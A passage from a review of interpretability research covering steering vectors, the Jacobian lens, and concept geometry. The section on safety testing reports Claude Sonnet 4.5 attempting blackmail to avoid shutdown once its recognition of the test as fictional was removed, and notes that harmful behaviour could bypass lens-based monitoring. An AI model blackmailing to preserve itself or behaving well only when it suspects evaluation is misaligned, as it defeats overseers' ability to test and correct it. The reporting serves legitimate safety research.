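The right-hand column needs caution, because a failed intervention may only mean that the researcher chose a poor vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works less well when the activation differences within pairs of training examples point in different directions. Their average then represents none of them well, even if the model uses the property in every case.

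### Finding unspoken words

The most extensive recent intervention study is Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for words that are represented in a model's activations but do not appear in its output. They studied Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, mainly Sonnet. "Global workspace" refers to a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a few items at a time available to many processes. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

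Their tool, the Jacobian lens, rests on a simple question: if an activation changed slightly, which words would become more likely, now or later? A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities. For layer $\ell$, they average it over 1,000 prompts, over positions $t$, and over the same and all later positions $t'$:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

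Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the model's output matrix gives one vector per token in the vocabulary. An activation's dot product with the vector for *spider* indicates how strongly the activation would, on average, push the model toward outputting "spider" at some point. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt.

Averaging also removes some effects that matter. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects are large, steady across later positions and consistent across contexts. If a direction raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, its average effect is zero, so the lens would miss it however much the model relies on it.

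Ostrow and colleagues also prove that the directions the lens selects can account for any share of the variance, even almost none. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the sums of a few lens vectors, usually up to 25, with positive weights. In Claude, it accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random vectors explain. A distance matrix computed from whole activations would therefore mostly reflect what lies outside the J-space, and could miss the part that matters most for reasoning.

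### Swapping and removing them

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens shows *spider*, a word that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the *spider* and *ant* vectors in the activations and left everything else unchanged. Suppose these vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and an activation is (5, 0, 7). It contains five units of *spider* and none of *ant*. Swapping the amounts gives five units of *ant* and none of *spider*, so the activation becomes (3, 4, 7). In the real model, the swap changed the top prediction from 8 to 6.

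Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Haiku and 70% on both Sonnet and Opus. Swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model first finds the animal and then uses it. This is evidence against the possibility that the *spider* vector worked only because it contains some of the vector for 8.

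These swaps use vectors that the lens selected for their effect on words, so the researchers also built a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the concept and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the concept's J-space values at their original levels, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time. Most of the remainder's effect had apparently passed through the J-space later in the computation.

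In the removal experiments, the researchers deleted the ten most active lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The broadest removal brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage barely changed. They removed random directions as a control, and used disturbances of equal length in other experiments.

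Whether the model uses a direction also depends on the task. When Sonnet was given a Spanish passage, *Spanish* appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or detect a French sentence in it. Swapping *Spanish* for *French* changed the language the model named, and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The model still continued the passage in Spanish and detected the French sentence. The same direction can therefore belong in the left column of the table for one task and in the right column for another.

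### What the swaps say about origin

Several of these interventions act on information that the text supplies. In one experiment, the prompts named a country, month, animal or number and asked for a related fact, such as the capital of France. When the model's representation of the named item was swapped for that of another, the model gave the answer for the new item in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. These results show that the model uses its representation of the item, but the prompt supplied the item.

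The same applies to the study's closest equivalent of moving along an ordered scale. When Sonnet had to state how many characters a line contained, swapping lens values in the forties for values in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65, but not its decision about where to break the next line. A simple program can count characters, so the count is not private either.

The spider question looks like better evidence because the word *spider* is absent from the prompt. That satisfies claim A, but the static vectors for *spins* and *webs* probably lie close to the vector for *spider*, and Gurnee and colleagues did not compare the lens with a baseline built from static vectors. It would help to test prompts whose meaning and word associations lead to different answers. For example, "The insect that a spider catches in its web" describes a *fly*, but its words are more closely associated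 with *spider*.

Arithmetic gives stronger evidence. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers, and patching showed that the same depths matter for the answer. The 42 is in neither the prompt nor the output, and computing it exactly requires multiplying two quantities. A sum of fixed contributions from the words could only approximate such products. Scoring this sum as a baseline over many calculations would show how much of the result is private.

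### A use in safety testing, and the limits of the lens

The researchers also tested whether unspoken words affect behaviour in a safety test, in which Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. While the model read the scenario, words such as *fake* and *fictional* appeared in the lens. The model said it was being tested in 71% of runs, but in only 3% when the researchers removed the vectors for these and related words. Removing them also raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

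This suggests that recognising the test had restrained the model in some runs. But removing the vector for *fake* also makes the model less likely to write "fake" in its reasoning, and what it writes affects what it does next. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of changing the model's unspoken assessment from the effect of changing the words it writes.

The lens has a vector only for concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some of its lists make no sense. It shows little in the first third of the network, which may reflect the model itself or a failure of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, so monitoring the J-space would not be enough. Anthropic collected commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from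 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who reports replicating some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### Steering through a hierarchy of concepts

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. It uses activations from intermediate layers and names of any length, whereas Park and colleagues' work on hierarchies covered only fixed output vectors for single tokens.

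1. For one kind of step, such as from a city to its country, average the Jacobian from the child's activation to the parent's over many examples. This gives a linear map, $o\approx Ws+b$, from child $s$ to parent $o$.
2. Run the map backwards from each parent's activation, using only the strongest $k$ dimensions of $W$. The result, averaged and scaled to length 1, is a vector for "part of Japan".
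3. To decode, assign a new child to the parent whose vector has the largest dot product with the child's activation.
4. To steer, subtract the vector for the true parent from the child's activation, add the vector for another parent, and check whether the model now gives the other parent a higher probability than the true one.

The researchers tested the maps on branches left out of training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They used only items whose parent the model could already identify. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B and include steering by simple averages of the children's activations for comparison.

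| Domain | Correct parent decoded | Steering succeeds | Steering with averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The steering scores need a control, because steering counts as successful whenever the new parent overtakes the old one, and a push that only erased the model's knowledge of the parent would achieve this about half the time. The transfer experiment partly provides that control. When Sakata and colleagues trained the map on one domain and used it on another, decoding mostly held up, but steering succeeded much less often and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. So a push from the wrong domain's map does not usually produce the effect. Pushing with random vectors of equal length would be a more direct check.

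The transfer result also shows how much decoding and use can differ, as do the scores for Qwen3 14B. On items that all four tested models knew, decoding organisms scored 0.80 in Qwen3 14B and steering them scored 0.12. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may not encode the relevant information linearly. The vectors may also be a poor match for the ones it uses.

Decoding and steering worked best when the map used 150–250 dimensions, in models whose activations have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. That number doesn't measure the size of the hierarchy. The data on people have only 35 categories at the second-lowest level, so their vectors span at most 35 dimensions, whatever the map's rank.

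The researchers also report that hierarchies in different domains have similar shapes. On a measure that compares clouds of points without matching them one to one, the average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary text. Some of this difference may come from processing, because the hierarchy vectors had passed through the backward map and the scaling, while the nouns were raw activations. Putting invented hierarchies with randomly assigned parents through the same steps would test this.

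None of the comparisons uses static vectors, so the study does not show whether the model builds the arrangement or its input supplies it. *Osaka* and *Japan* often occur together, and Nava and Wyart showed that word counts alone can produce a hierarchical geometry.

### A "causal" geometry that random directions matched

Even a geometry with a causal interpretation in theory can fail a control. Park and others had proposed measuring angles between concepts after rescaling the space according to how the model's output vectors vary, and called the result the causal inner product. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether this rescaling helps carry a concept's direction from one language to another.

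They rescaled each language's space, rotated one space onto the other, and compared the transported direction with the one found directly in the target language. The control applied the same amounts of rescaling along random perpendicular directions. For example, if the real amounts were 3 along one axis and 1 along another, the control would use 3 and 1 along two randomly chosen perpendicular axes.

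Over 17 models and four language pairs, the real geometry beat a plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and the random geometry did so 51.0% of the time (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from the amounts of rescaling, not the particular directions. Both rates are close to 50%, however, so there was hardly any benefit. The experiment is evidence against using this geometry to move concepts between languages, but it did not test whether steering along the directions changes a model's output.

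The Jacobian lens passed a related control. Gurnee and colleagues looked for attention heads that copy lens vectors faithfully from one position to another, then repeated the search after rotating the whole set of vectors at random. The rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, but they no longer found heads as specialised. When they switched off the heads found for the real vectors, the rate at which the model reported an artificially inserted concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off random heads from the same layers did not lower the rate.

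Acharya and colleagues' steering experiments also show why matching a random control vector to a concept vector by length can be inadequate. They split concept vectors into parts along the directions in which the output vectors vary most and least. At one steering strength in Gemma-2-2b, the high-variance part raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by 4.8%, and the low-variance part raised it by 1.8%. Three of five models showed this pattern at strengths chosen after seeing the results. In 15 of the 17 models, concept vectors also lay closer to the low-variance directions than random vectors did. A random vector of equal length may therefore do more general damage than a concept vector, which is a reason to match controls by how much they disrupt unrelated text, as *How Far Can You Steer?* did.
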